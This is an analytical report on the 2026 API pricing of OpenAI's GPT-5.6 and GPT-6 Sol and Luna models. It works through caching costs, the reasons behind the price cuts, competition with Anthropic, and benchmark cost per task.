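Caching can still reduce the cost of the instructions. If 500 of the 2,000 tokens in each prompt are the same instructions, they are too short to cache, but OpenAI suggests adding useful examples until they reach the 1,024-token minimum. A million copies of the 500-token version cost $50 at the ordinary rate, while a million cached copies of a 1,024-token version cost about $10. The total bill would fall from $300 to about $260, even with longer prompts. On a job of this size, the original instructions need to be only slightly longer than 100 tokens for this to save money.

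The saving from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna depends on the mix of input and output, because the output price fell further. The overall saving is the average of the two cuts, weighted by how much of the old bill went on each:

saving = 50% × input share of the old bill + 58.3% × output share of the old bill

In the document job, input made up 62.5% of the $640 bill and output 37.5%, which gives a saving of 53%. For other mixes, the cost per million output tokens, including the input that goes with them, would be:

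| Input tokens per output token | GPT-5.6 Luna after July | GPT-6 Luna | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.40 | $0.60 | 57.1% |
| 10 | $3.20 | $1.50 | 53.1% |
| 100 | $21.20 | $10.50 | 50.5% |

Hidden reasoning tokens count as output, so they move a job towards the top of the table. If Luna generated 1,000 reasoning tokens for each of the million documents, the GPT-6 bill would rise from $300 to $800. The saving compared with GPT-5.6 Luna would rise from 53% to 57%, assuming the older model generated as many reasoning tokens.

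### An agent session on Sol

The million documents are separate requests with mostly new input, whereas an agent resends much of the same text with each request. For example, an agent session on Sol might use 1.8 million cached tokens, 150,000 tokens written to the cache, 50,000 tokens of ordinary input and 40,000 tokens of output. An agent could reach roughly these totals in 19 requests if each one added about 10,500 tokens to the conversation and resent all the earlier text. The last prompt would be the longest, at about 200,000 tokens, which is still under the long-context threshold.

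The bill for GPT-6.1 Sol depends on whether OpenAI changed the write rate when it lowered the cached rate. It did not. OpenAI's October rate card lists cached input at $0.10 and cache writes at $2.50, the same write rate as for GPT-6 Sol. With the GPT-5.6 Sol rates from the August promotion, which OpenAI listed as $0.40 for cached input and $5 for cache writes, the three bills are:

| Part of the session | Tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol |
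|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.720 | $0.360 | $0.180 |
| Cache writes | 150,000 | $0.750 | $0.375 | $0.375 |
| Ordinary input | 50,000 | $0.200 | $0.100 | $0.100 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.800 | $0.400 | $0.400 |
| Total | 2,040,000 | $2.470 | $1.235 | $1.055 |

The session costs half as much on GPT-6 Sol as on GPT-5.6 Sol because all four rates, including the cache-write rate, fell by half. The session would have cost $3.29 at GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices, which include the $0.50 cached rate listed in the forum post *Sol now costs over 20% less*.

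Caching saves this customer more than the September price cut did. Without caching, the session would cost $4.40 on GPT-6 Sol, more than three times the $1.235 in the table. Tokens read from the cache make up 88% of the session's tokens but only 29% of the bill. Tokens written to the cache cost slightly more in total, although there are only a twelfth as many.

That also limits how much GPT-6.1 Sol's cheaper cached input saves. OpenAI advertised the $0.10 rate as 95% below the ordinary input price and 50% below GPT-6 Sol's cached rate. Both figures are correct, but the session costs only about 15% less because the other three rates stayed the same. The customer-service emails would cost only 1% less, because most of their cost is output.

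The hit rate in this session is 90%. On GPT-6 Sol, a session with the same 2 million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens would cost $1.58 at the 83% hit rate that Mikhantyev's team started with and $1.21 at 91%, a saving of 23%. These figures assume that every input token that misses the cache is a write. For an agent like this, reducing cache misses could save more than moving from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol.

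GPT-6.2 Sol has the same rates as GPT-6.1 Sol, so the session would again cost $1.055 with the same token counts. But starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI adds the text of the `instructions` field, where many programs put their standing instructions, after the rest of the prompt and bills it as ordinary input on every request. If a program kept 4,000 tokens of instructions there, they would cost about 15 cents over 19 requests, compared with less than 2 cents in a cached message at the start of the conversation. A developer who switches to GPT-6.2 Sol without moving them would therefore lose most of the saving from the cheaper cached rate.

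## Why the prices fell

OpenAI says it cut prices because its models became cheaper to run. For the July cuts to GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, it described the engineering work and gave two savings figures as percentages. For the lower September prices, it cited only general improvements in caching and inference (running a trained model to produce answers). Journalists and independent writers have also pointed to competition from inexpensive Chinese models and from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

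OpenAI says that serving the models became a good deal cheaper and that it passed the saving on to customers. There is more public evidence for the first claim than for the second, because a company can also lower a price by accepting a smaller profit margin.

### The engineering work in July

The day before the July cuts, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) described how the company's engineers had used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to get more output from the same hardware.

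Part of the work was load balancing, which means deciding which group of chips handles each request. If some chips are overloaded while others wait, OpenAI is paying for idle hardware. Sol analyzed live traffic, found imbalances that engineers had overlooked and tested new routing rules. OpenAI says this "dramatically reduced" its serving costs but gives no figure.

Sol also worked on the calculation that produces each token. Chips often sit idle during this calculation while data moves in and out of memory. Sol looked for steps to compute in advance, skip or run in parallel. It then rewrote the production kernels, the low-level code that runs the model's mathematical operations on the chips. The rewrite and other kernel improvements reduced end-to-end serving costs by 20%.

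A further saving came from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. If the main model accepts three of them, it has produced those three tokens in one pass instead of three. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the design of its own draft model and supervised the training, stepping in when hardware failed. OpenAI says this work raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%.

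Sol also tuned the serving settings, such as how many requests to process together and how to divide the work among chips. The best settings depend on the length of the prompts and answers, and engineers had relied on rules of thumb because there were too many combinations to test. OpenAI gives no figure for this either.

The post also describes savings outside the serving system. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to take a more direct path through a task, and Codex limits the output of any one tool to 10,000 tokens by default. Changes like these make a job cheaper by reducing the number of tokens it uses, but they don't explain a lower price per token.

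### How much of Luna's 80% cut the savings explain

When it announced the July price cuts, OpenAI said it was "passing those gains on to customers". The published gains are much smaller than the cut to Luna. If the 20% and 15% improvements are separate, and both apply to the whole cost of serving Luna, the new cost is:

0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70 of the old cost

That is a 30% fall in cost, while Luna's price fell by 80%. For costs to have fallen as far as the price, load balancing, tuning and anything else OpenAI did would have had to cut the remaining cost by 71%. OpenAI may have meant a cut that large by "dramatically", but it hasn't said so.

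Luna could still have been profitable after the cut if its launch price was far above its cost. With a 30% saving in serving costs, OpenAI would break even at the new price if those costs were originally about 29% of the launch price. That implies a launch margin of about 71%, which is high but not absurd for software. In that case, most of the price cut would have come from a lower margin.

The savings may also have come too early to explain the cut. The engineering post describes them as one reason the GPT-5.6 models were good value at their launch prices. Any savings OpenAI had already counted when it set those prices in June could not have funded a further cut in July.

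The speed of the cut raises a similar doubt. FutureSearch's *Is OpenAI Profitable?* (2024, reviewed again in August 2026) cites a study in which better algorithms alone made models about three times cheaper a year at the same capability. At that rate a fivefold fall would take almost 18 months, but OpenAI cut Luna's price fivefold after 34 days. Engineering with AI may now lower costs faster than that, but a launch price set well above cost seems a likelier explanation.

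OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and Terra's by 20% but left Sol's unchanged, although it described the improvements as applying across its serving system. Terra's cut happens to match the kernel saving. Sol's customers got a faster paid service instead of a lower price, and waited three weeks for a discount that OpenAI called promotional. OpenAI gives no breakdown by model, so the cost of serving Luna may have fallen more than the others' costs, but Luna also had the cheapest rivals.

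### What OpenAI said in September

*OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* reports that OpenAI attributed the GPT-6 prices to "improvements in caching and inference", and Franzen gives the same explanation. OpenAI did not give a serving-cost figure for these improvements comparable to July's 20%. The main efficiency figure in the launch coverage came from GitHub, and it measures one customer's use of the cache, not OpenAI's costs.

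Better caching saves OpenAI money, but it does little to explain the lower output prices, because a model still has to generate every new token. Customers also already paid 90% less for input read from the cache, so a higher hit rate would have lowered their bills without any change to the price list. OpenAI may have used savings on input to lower its output prices. Otherwise, most of the cut in output prices has to come from cheaper inference or from the new models themselves.

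GPT-6 Sol may be cheaper to run than GPT-5.6 Sol. A smaller model needs less computation per token, and a smaller Sol would fit its move from the top of the range to the middle. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) described the release as a price cut "dressed as a model launch", partly because an early independent test found only a slight improvement in Sol's capability. Such a small gain would be consistent with OpenAI having aimed to lower costs while keeping performance about the same, but it doesn't prove that.

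Anthropic gave a similar reason for its own price cut on the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve than Opus 5". OpenAI's claim is more believable because a second company also reported lower serving costs for its own model, but the reports don't show how much either company saved.

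### Pressure from competitors

Axios reported in July that cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their higher prices. It also reported that customers had lately become much more interested in price. Woolf argues that models have become hard to tell apart in everyday use, and that a developer can often switch by changing a single setting. A company therefore can't charge much more than its rivals for long.

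OpenAI considered this competition when it cut Luna's price. It published a chart of model quality against cost per task, and Woolf notes that Luna would have lost to China's DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart without the cut. The new price also won customers from American rivals. When OpenAI announced the cut, Willison (2026) calculated that Luna was now cheaper than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and moved a demonstration site from Gemini to Luna.

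Woolf sees "a clear tit-for-tat" between OpenAI and Anthropic in the months that followed. These are the main moves:

| Date in 2026 | Company | Price change |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Makes Claude Sonnet 5's introductory $2/$10 permanent |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Starts the GPT-5.6 Sol promotion |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Launches Claude Fable 5.1 with cached input 75% cheaper than Fable 5's |
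| 22 September | Anthropic | Launches Claude Opus 5.5, 20% cheaper than Opus 5 on input and output |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| 29 September | OpenAI | Halves the cached-input rate with GPT-6.1 Sol |

Anthropic had planned to raise Sonnet 5's price after the introductory period, but in August it decided to keep the price at $2/$10. This meant OpenAI faced a lasting competitor at that price while GPT-5.6 Sol still cost $5/$30. OpenAI began its Sol promotion eleven days after Anthropic's decision and then gave GPT-6 Sol the same rates as Sonnet 5. The match could be a coincidence, since the rates are round numbers.

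The change on 29 September is harder to put down to chance. Opus 5.5's cached input costs 5% of its ordinary input price. A week after Opus 5.5 came out, OpenAI cut GPT-6 Sol's cached rate from 10% of its ordinary input price to 5% and left Sol's other standard rates unchanged. OpenAI might have found a new way to cut its costs that week, but matching a rival is the simpler explanation.

### The 90 minutes after Opus 5.5

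The News International's *OpenAI cuts API prices in half for GPT-6 Sol, Luna models* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna 90 minutes after Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Willison put the gap at around an hour and called the day's releases part of "a new price war". Riley's headline, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters* (2026), presented OpenAI's release as a response to Anthropic's.

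The models themselves can't have been a response to Opus 5.5, because a model can't be trained in 90 minutes. OpenAI had also prepared the launch beforehand. Digital Matters points out that OpenAI compared its new models with Opus 5 rather than Opus 5.5, and that GitHub offered both new models in its Copilot assistant on the same day.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI brought its announcement forward after seeing Anthropic's or changed its prices at the last moment, though both were possible and a price takes only minutes to edit. The two companies may have picked the same day by chance or because each had heard about the other's plans. The earlier price changes are better evidence of competition than the 90-minute gap between the announcements, because OpenAI had weeks to respond to them.

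### OpenAI's margins

If OpenAI had a large margin before the cuts, it could have afforded them without much engineering progress. The relevant measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Published estimates for the whole company vary widely:

- Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported from audited accounts that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. That gives a margin of about 43%.
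- Sacra, which researches private companies, gives 33%. PitchBook (2026) gives the same figure but says it includes about $2.9 billion spent on running models for people who use ChatGPT free. If PitchBook's figures are for 2025, leaving out that cost would raise the margin to about 55%.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference from August to December 2025 and took in $6 billion. A third of revenue was left before other costs.
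- PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Compute Margin’ Doubles Over Nearly Two Years* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's margin on paying users was 70% in October 2025, counting only the cost of running the models. It had been 52% at the end of 2024.

None of these margins is for the API alone, which FutureSearch says OpenAI has never disclosed, and all of them cover periods before GPT-5.6. They can still show how much serving costs would have had to fall for OpenAI to break even after each price cut. For a starting margin *m* and a price cut *d*, the required fall in cost is 1 − (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *m*).

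| Gross margin before the cut | Fall in cost needed after a 50% price cut | Fall in cost needed after an 80% price cut |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 25% | 70% |
| 43% | 12% | 65% |
| 70% | None | 33% |

If the margin on GPT-5.6 Sol was 70% at its promotional price, OpenAI could have halved that price without cutting costs and kept a 40% margin. If the margin was 33%, it would have needed to cut costs by a quarter to break even. Luna's July price cut required substantial savings at every margin in the table, and only at 70% are the required savings close to the 30% that OpenAI's published figures could account for. Luna's margin may have been higher or lower than the company's average.

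### Are the prices below cost?

Some critics argue that AI companies sell their services at a loss. Heavy use can make this a serious problem for subscriptions, which charge a fixed monthly fee, but it doesn't create the same gap for the API, where customers pay for every token. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* reports calculations by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which ran long coding and agent tasks on OpenAI and Anthropic subscriptions to compare what subscribers pay with what they can use.

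Zitron doubts that OpenAI can become sustainable or profitable. The company's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion. However, research and development accounted for $19.18 billion of its costs, and revenue was well above the cost of providing the service, so OpenAI could lose money overall and still earn something on the tokens it sells. The accounts don't rule out losses on particular models, which OpenAI could probably fund for some time. Sacra cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it brings in between 2026 and 2030.

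Low prices can also make commercial sense if they increase use enough. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* quotes Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, as writing that the July cuts "expand the range of work that becomes practical". After an 80% cut, OpenAI would need to sell five times as many Luna tokens to earn the same revenue. That kind of growth has happened before, although FutureSearch predicted in 2024 that price cuts would keep shrinking OpenAI's API revenue. FutureSearch now says its prediction was badly wrong, because annualized API revenue rose in a year from about $500 million, by its estimate, to about $3.3 billion.

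More use only helps if OpenAI has the chips to serve it. In July the company said demand was growing faster than its capacity. Selling tokens below cost would then be odd, because they would use hardware that could serve better-paying customers. Efficiency gains would free some of that hardware, which is a good reason to think OpenAI's cost explanation is at least partly true.

### Cost savings and competition together

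The two explanations are compatible. Lower costs let OpenAI charge less, but a company with no serious rivals could have kept the savings as profit. Competition better explains why Luna's price fell so much more than Terra's, and why OpenAI matched Anthropic's ratio for cached input within a week. FutureSearch reached a similar conclusion about an OpenAI price cut in August 2024, because it came less than three months after the previous one, too soon for costs to have fallen as far, and followed strong new models from Anthropic and Meta.

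OpenAI's figures can account for Terra's July price cut and perhaps a third of Luna's. Its explanation for September is plausible but includes no figures, and a 50% cut could have come from lower costs, a lower margin or both. Calculating how much each contributed would require each model's cost per token before and after the change, which OpenAI does not publish.

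## Cost per task in the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 series

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Sol costs about 47% less per benchmark task than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna costs about 61% less than GPT-5.6 Luna. Both figures come from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model on the same tests and calculates the API cost. Sol's saving is slightly smaller than its token price cut because GPT-6 Sol uses slightly more tokens. Luna's saving is larger than its price cut, even though GPT-6 Luna generates more output than GPT-5.6 Luna.

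Cost per task is the average API bill for one benchmark task. If all of a model's rates change by the same proportion, then:

new cost ÷ old cost = (new price ÷ old price) × (new token use ÷ old token use)

A model with half the price per token cuts the cost of a task by 40% instead of 50% if it uses 20% more tokens, and saves nothing if it uses twice as many.

Using fewer tokens can also partly offset a higher token price. Every rate for GPT-6 Astra was 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) reports a cost per task of $3.26 for Astra and $1.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of 1.6. Astra must therefore have used about a third fewer tokens per task, weighted by price.

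### How Artificial Analysis calculates it

The tasks come from the Intelligence Index, a composite score built from a range of tests. Artificial Analysis gives these weights for version 4.3, which it was using in September:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office work within complex projects written by industry experts | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, and avoid guessing when it doesn't know | 15% |
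| GDPval-AA v2 | Economically valuable work tasks | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software, science and operations work through a command line | 10% |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 10% |
| GDP.pdf | Work with documents | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions | 10% |
| CritPt | Solve physics problems | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out business workflows across several applications | 5% |
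| AA-LCR v1.1 | Reason over long texts | 5% |

For each test, the company adds up the charges for ordinary input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and answers, then divides by the number of tasks. It averages the results using the weights in the table, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Luna* explains:

cost per task = sum over all tests of weight × (bill for the test ÷ number of tasks in it)

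When it introduced the measure in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) described a simpler method, dividing the total bill by the number of tasks. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one test has 900 short questions at 2 cents each and another has 100 long jobs at $2 each. The simple average is about 22 cents, because most of the tasks are short questions. If both tests have equal weight, the weighted average is $1.01.

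Both methods include tasks the model fails. A model that stops early will have a low cost per task and probably a low score, so the cost is useful only alongside the score.

Costs from different versions of the index aren't comparable either. GPT-6 Astra at low effort cost $0.46 a task on version 4.1.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*, and $0.82 on version 4.3. Astra's token prices were the same, so the 78% increase came from changes to the tests and how Artificial Analysis averages them.

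The change of version hides most of the effect of Luna's July price cut. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) put GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 per task in early July. In September the figure was $0.18, although OpenAI had cut Luna's token price by 80% in between. GPT-5.6 Sol's cost per task rose from $1.04 to $1.99 while its token price fell, and its output per task roughly doubled, from 15,000 to 29,000 tokens.

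### Sol's fall from $1.99 to $1.05

The launch-day results for both new models appear in a report on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, 钛媒体's *GPT-6 Sol和Luna上线，打折比梁文锋还狠*. It gives GPT-6 Sol's cost as $1.06 a task, which Artificial Analysis put at $1.05 a week later. All these figures are for maximum effort:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index score | 47 | 48 | 38 | 37 |
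| Cost per task | $1.99 | $1.05 | $0.18 | $0.07 |
| Output tokens per task | 29,000 | 31,000 | 41,000 | 51,000 |

Sol's cost per task fell by 47%. It would have fallen by 50%, to just under $1.00, if token use had not changed, so GPT-6 Sol used 5% or 6% more tokens overall. This is consistent with the 7% rise in output tokens.

The calculation assumes, almost certainly correctly, that the $1.99 reflects the promotional price of $4/$20 and not the June price of $5/$30. Artificial Analysis lists a blended price of $3.08 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol and $7.70 for Astra. The first is exactly 40% of the second, the same ratio as $4/$20 to Astra's $10/$50. The token counts are also consistent with the promotional price. If the $1.99 had been at June prices, the price change alone would have cut the cost to between $0.66 and $0.80, and GPT-6 Sol would have needed at least 30% more tokens to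 reach $1.05.

At June prices, the same GPT-5.6 Sol tasks would have cost about $2.63. Measured from there, the fall is 60%.

Even with the model reasoning at full effort, output accounts for only 29% of the $1.99 bill, since 29,000 tokens at $20 per million cost $0.58. The rest pays for input, much of it probably earlier text that an agent sends again at each step. Output's share is closer to that in the agent session priced earlier, where it was 32% of the cost on GPT-6 Sol, than to that in the customer-service emails, where it was 87%.

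A one-point gain in the index is small, but a customer who was satisfied with GPT-5.6 Sol can get much the same results for about half the money.

A customer using GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort could already have saved more by switching to GPT-6 Astra at low effort than by switching to GPT-6 Sol at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 46, one point less than GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, and cost $0.82 per task, which was 59% less. GPT-6 Sol at maximum effort scored two points higher than GPT-6 Astra at low effort but cost more per task, even though its price per token is one-fifth of GPT-6 Astra's.

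### Luna costs less but loses a point

GPT-5.6 Luna's cost of $0.18 per task must reflect the reduced price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At the June price of $1 and $6, its 41,000 output tokens alone would have cost about $0.25.

Luna's cost per task fell 61%, from $0.18 to $0.07, which is more than the cut in either of its rates (50% on input and 58% on output). GPT-6 Luna also generated 24% more output tokens, which should have made the saving smaller. Lower prices therefore can't explain the whole fall for Luna, so 钛媒体's conclusion that both new models are simply sold for less is a good description only of Sol.

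The difference must come from input costs. Output accounted for about 5 of the old 18 cents and about 2.5 of the new 7, leaving 13 and 4.5 cents for input. Halving the input rates alone would have reduced the 13 cents to 6.5, so GPT-6 Luna's input cost was roughly a third lower than the price cut explains. Because the published costs are rounded to the nearest cent, the true figure could be anywhere from about 20% to 40%. Luna may have finished tasks in fewer steps, or more of its input may have come from the cache. Caching is a plausible part of the explanation because OpenAI announced improvements to it on the same day.

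The 61% saving compares models with different scores, and GPT-5.6 Luna could already be run for less money at a lower score. At xhigh, one setting below maximum, it scored 35 for $0.09 a task. Linear interpolation between those two settings suggests that matching GPT-6 Luna's score of 37 would have cost about $0.15. GPT-6 Luna's $0.07 is 53% below that, which is probably a fairer estimate of the saving at equal quality. GPT-6 Luna at maximum effort also scored higher and cost less than GPT-5.6 Luna at xhigh.

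Luna's other loss was in coding. Digital Matters reports that GPT-6 Luna scored two points below GPT-5.6 Luna on the Coding Agent Index, which tests a model together with a harness, the program that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. In July that index contained three tests:

- DeepSWE, on software engineering in real codebases
- Terminal-Bench v2, on work through a command line
- SWE-Atlas-QnA, on technical questions

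GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna then scored 80, 77 and 75. A two-point difference is therefore about the same as the gap between Terra and Luna when Terra cost roughly twice as much per coding task.

The index has since changed. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* describes version 2.1, which has 132 software tasks from FrontierCode, 66 from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 124 technical questions from SWE-Atlas. The three tests count equally, and each score is the average of three attempts per task.

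Some of Luna's two-point drop on the Coding Agent Index may be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol later scored three points higher on the index at xhigh than at maximum effort, which suggests that small differences don't always reflect ability. Developers who use Luna for coding should still test GPT-6 Luna before switching. The index doesn't measure summarizing or extracting text, the jobs OpenAI recommends Luna for.

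### What effort does to score and cost

Maximum effort is not what most developers use, since Sol and Luna default to medium. Artificial Analysis published index 4.3 scores for GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra at every setting:

| Effort | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 17 | 45 |
| Low | 22 | 46 |
| Medium | 26 | 50 |
| High | 33 | 51 |
| Xhigh | 35 | 53 |
| Max | 38 | 53 |

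Luna depends much more on reasoning than Astra does. Its score more than doubles from the bottom of the table to the top, while Astra's rises by eight points. Luna's score of 38 doesn't apply at medium, where it scored 26.

Raising the effort level can add a lot to the cost for a few more points. Going from xhigh to max effort doubled GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per task, from $0.09 to $0.18, and raised its score by three points. Astra cost $3.26 per task at max effort, about four times the $0.82 it cost at low effort, and scored seven points higher.

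Effort settings change both score and cost, so each model covers a range of costs per task, and the ranges overlap. Artificial Analysis plots each effort setting as a separate entry and marks the cost frontier, the set of entries for which no other entry scores as high at a lower cost per task.

GPT-5.6 Terra was never on that frontier in July. Artificial Analysis' *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) found that for every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher at no extra cost or matched Terra's score for less. The results at maximum effort don't reveal this:

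| July 2026, index 4.1, max effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |

Sol at a lower setting could match Terra's score without costing more, so developers who wanted something between Sol and Luna were better off running Sol at that setting than using Terra.

By September, Terra at maximum effort cost $1.40 a task on the newer index and scored 42. GPT-6 Sol scored six points more and cost 25% less. The two models had the same input price and Terra's output price was only 20% higher, so some of the saving came from GPT-6 Sol using fewer tokens. Willison wrote on the day of the release that there was no longer any reason to use Terra, and these results support that.

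### OpenAI's comparisons of old and new models

In its launch announcement, OpenAI compared the two generations on several tests, at effort settings it chose. For one test, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%*, OpenAI took real conversations in which users had flagged mistakes, removed identifying details and counted each model's factual errors. GPT-6 Sol made about half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna, at its higher effort settings, matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost.

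Price alone can't produce a ratio of one to a hundred. Each of GPT-6 Luna's rates is a fortieth of GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional rate, so Luna must also have used only about 40% as many tokens. Two other comparisons between the same models give quite different results:

| Comparison | Luna's cost as a share of Sol's | Luna's implied token use |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality test, Luna at higher effort | 1/100 | 0.4 times Sol's |
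| Intelligence Index, both at max | 1/28 | 1.4 times Sol's |
| OSWorld 2.0, Luna at max and Sol at medium | 1/10 | 4 times Sol's |

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer. OpenAI used an offline set of tasks and gave credit for partly completed ones. 钛媒体 reports that Luna at maximum effort beat GPT-5.6 Sol at medium for about a tenth of the cost. Luna evidently needed much more effort than Sol, but its low token prices kept the cost down.

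The hundredfold saving therefore applies to one kind of work, and perhaps to a favorable pair of effort settings. Luna scored ten points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, so the saving doesn't mean that Luna can replace it in general.

OpenAI cautioned that it had picked conversations likely to cause errors, so the test does not measure how often the models make errors in ordinary use. If many of the flagged answers came from GPT-5.6 models, the selection would also count against those models, because a set of one model's known mistakes tends to make almost any other model look better, even one that is no more accurate overall. The halving of errors is still large enough that some real improvement is likely.

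OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored substantially higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCode, a coding test from the coding company Cognition. It measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes, a stricter standard than whether the code runs. On DeepSWE v1.1, GPT-6 Sol scored 68.8% and GPT-6 Luna 66.6%, both at maximum effort. The gap is small given that their token prices differ by a factor of twenty, and Luna looks better at coding on this test than on the Coding Agent Index.

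AutomationBench, built by the workflow-software company Zapier, tests models on business workflows across 47 tools. In the version that Artificial Analysis runs, a model gets 657 unpublished tasks in areas such as finance, sales and customer support. It must work out how to use the simulated applications on its own. It earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but scores zero on a task if it breaks any of the rules.

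OpenAI's headline comparison on this test was with a Claude model rather than GPT-5.6, but Zapier's public results also include Astra. In those results, as quoted by 钛媒体, GPT-6 Sol scored 33.2% at xhigh for $0.27 a task, and Astra scored 41.4% at max for $1.73. These scores appear to be the share of workflows finished in full, because Artificial Analysis found that Astra fully completed 41.6% in its own run. If so, dividing cost by score puts each finished workflow at about $0.81 for Sol and $4.18 for Astra. Sol is therefore much cheaper, provided that someone can catch the roughly two-thirds of workflows it doesn't finish.

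### Cheaper tasks at an unchanged list price

The next two Sol models kept the $2/$10 list price, but their cost per task fell. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task, 31% less than GPT-6 Sol a week earlier and 64% less than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also scored 52, four points more than GPT-6 Sol.

GPT-6.1 Sol cost less per task even though it generated 10–30% more output tokens, depending on the effort setting. The extra output would have added 3 to 9 cents per task, so the saving again came from input. GPT-6 Sol's $1.05 per task included about $0.31 for output and $0.74 for everything else. GPT-6.1 Sol's non-output costs were $0.32 to $0.38, roughly half as much.

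OpenAI's halving of the cached input rate can explain only part of the drop in cost. Even if the whole $0.74 had gone on cached input, the lower rate would have saved only half of it, and some must have gone on cache writes and ordinary input, whose prices didn't change. In the agent session priced earlier, the lower cached rate cut the bill by only about 15%. GPT-6.1 Sol probably also took fewer steps per task, or more of its input was cached.

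Every effort setting of GPT-6.1 Sol was on the cost frontier when the model came out. Earlier in September, before GPT-6 Sol's release, all five of Astra's reasoning settings had been on the frontier. GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort scored higher than Astra did at low, medium or high, and it cost less than Astra's low setting. Astra scored higher than GPT-6.1 Sol only at its top two settings, by one point, and at max it cost more than four times as much per task.

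On the Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh scored one point above Astra and six points above GPT-6 Sol at max. Its cost per task was less than 15% of Astra's.

For GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, Artificial Analysis used version 5 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis describes version 5.0.1 as nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI’s release of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Costs in dollars don't carry over from version 4.3, but each Sol can be set against GPT-6 Astra on the same version:

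| Model, at max effort | List price | Score minus GPT-6 Astra's | Cost per task as a share of GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4/$20 | −6 | 61% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2/$10 | −5 | 32% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2/$10 | −1 | 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (index 5) | $2/$10 | 0 | About 15% |

If the change of index didn't affect the ratio much, Sol's cost per task fell by about half between September and November, even though its main list price didn't change. The September price cut produced a proportional fall of about the same size.

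GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Coding Agent Index, mainly because its score on the technical questions fell by 14 points. Artificial Analysis found that it was more likely to leave key facts out of its answers. Shorter answers reduce the cost of a task, but developers also pay for any follow-up requests they need to get the missing facts.

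## Token prices of rival models and what "Sonnet-class" means

GPT-6 Sol costs the same per token as Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's mid-priced model, so Franzen's launch report for the news site VentureBeat described Sol as having "Sonnet-class token pricing". The phrase doesn't imply that the two models are equally capable. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model from Moonshot, came out in October at the same $2/$10 price. It scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, seven points more than GPT-6 Sol, according to *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026).

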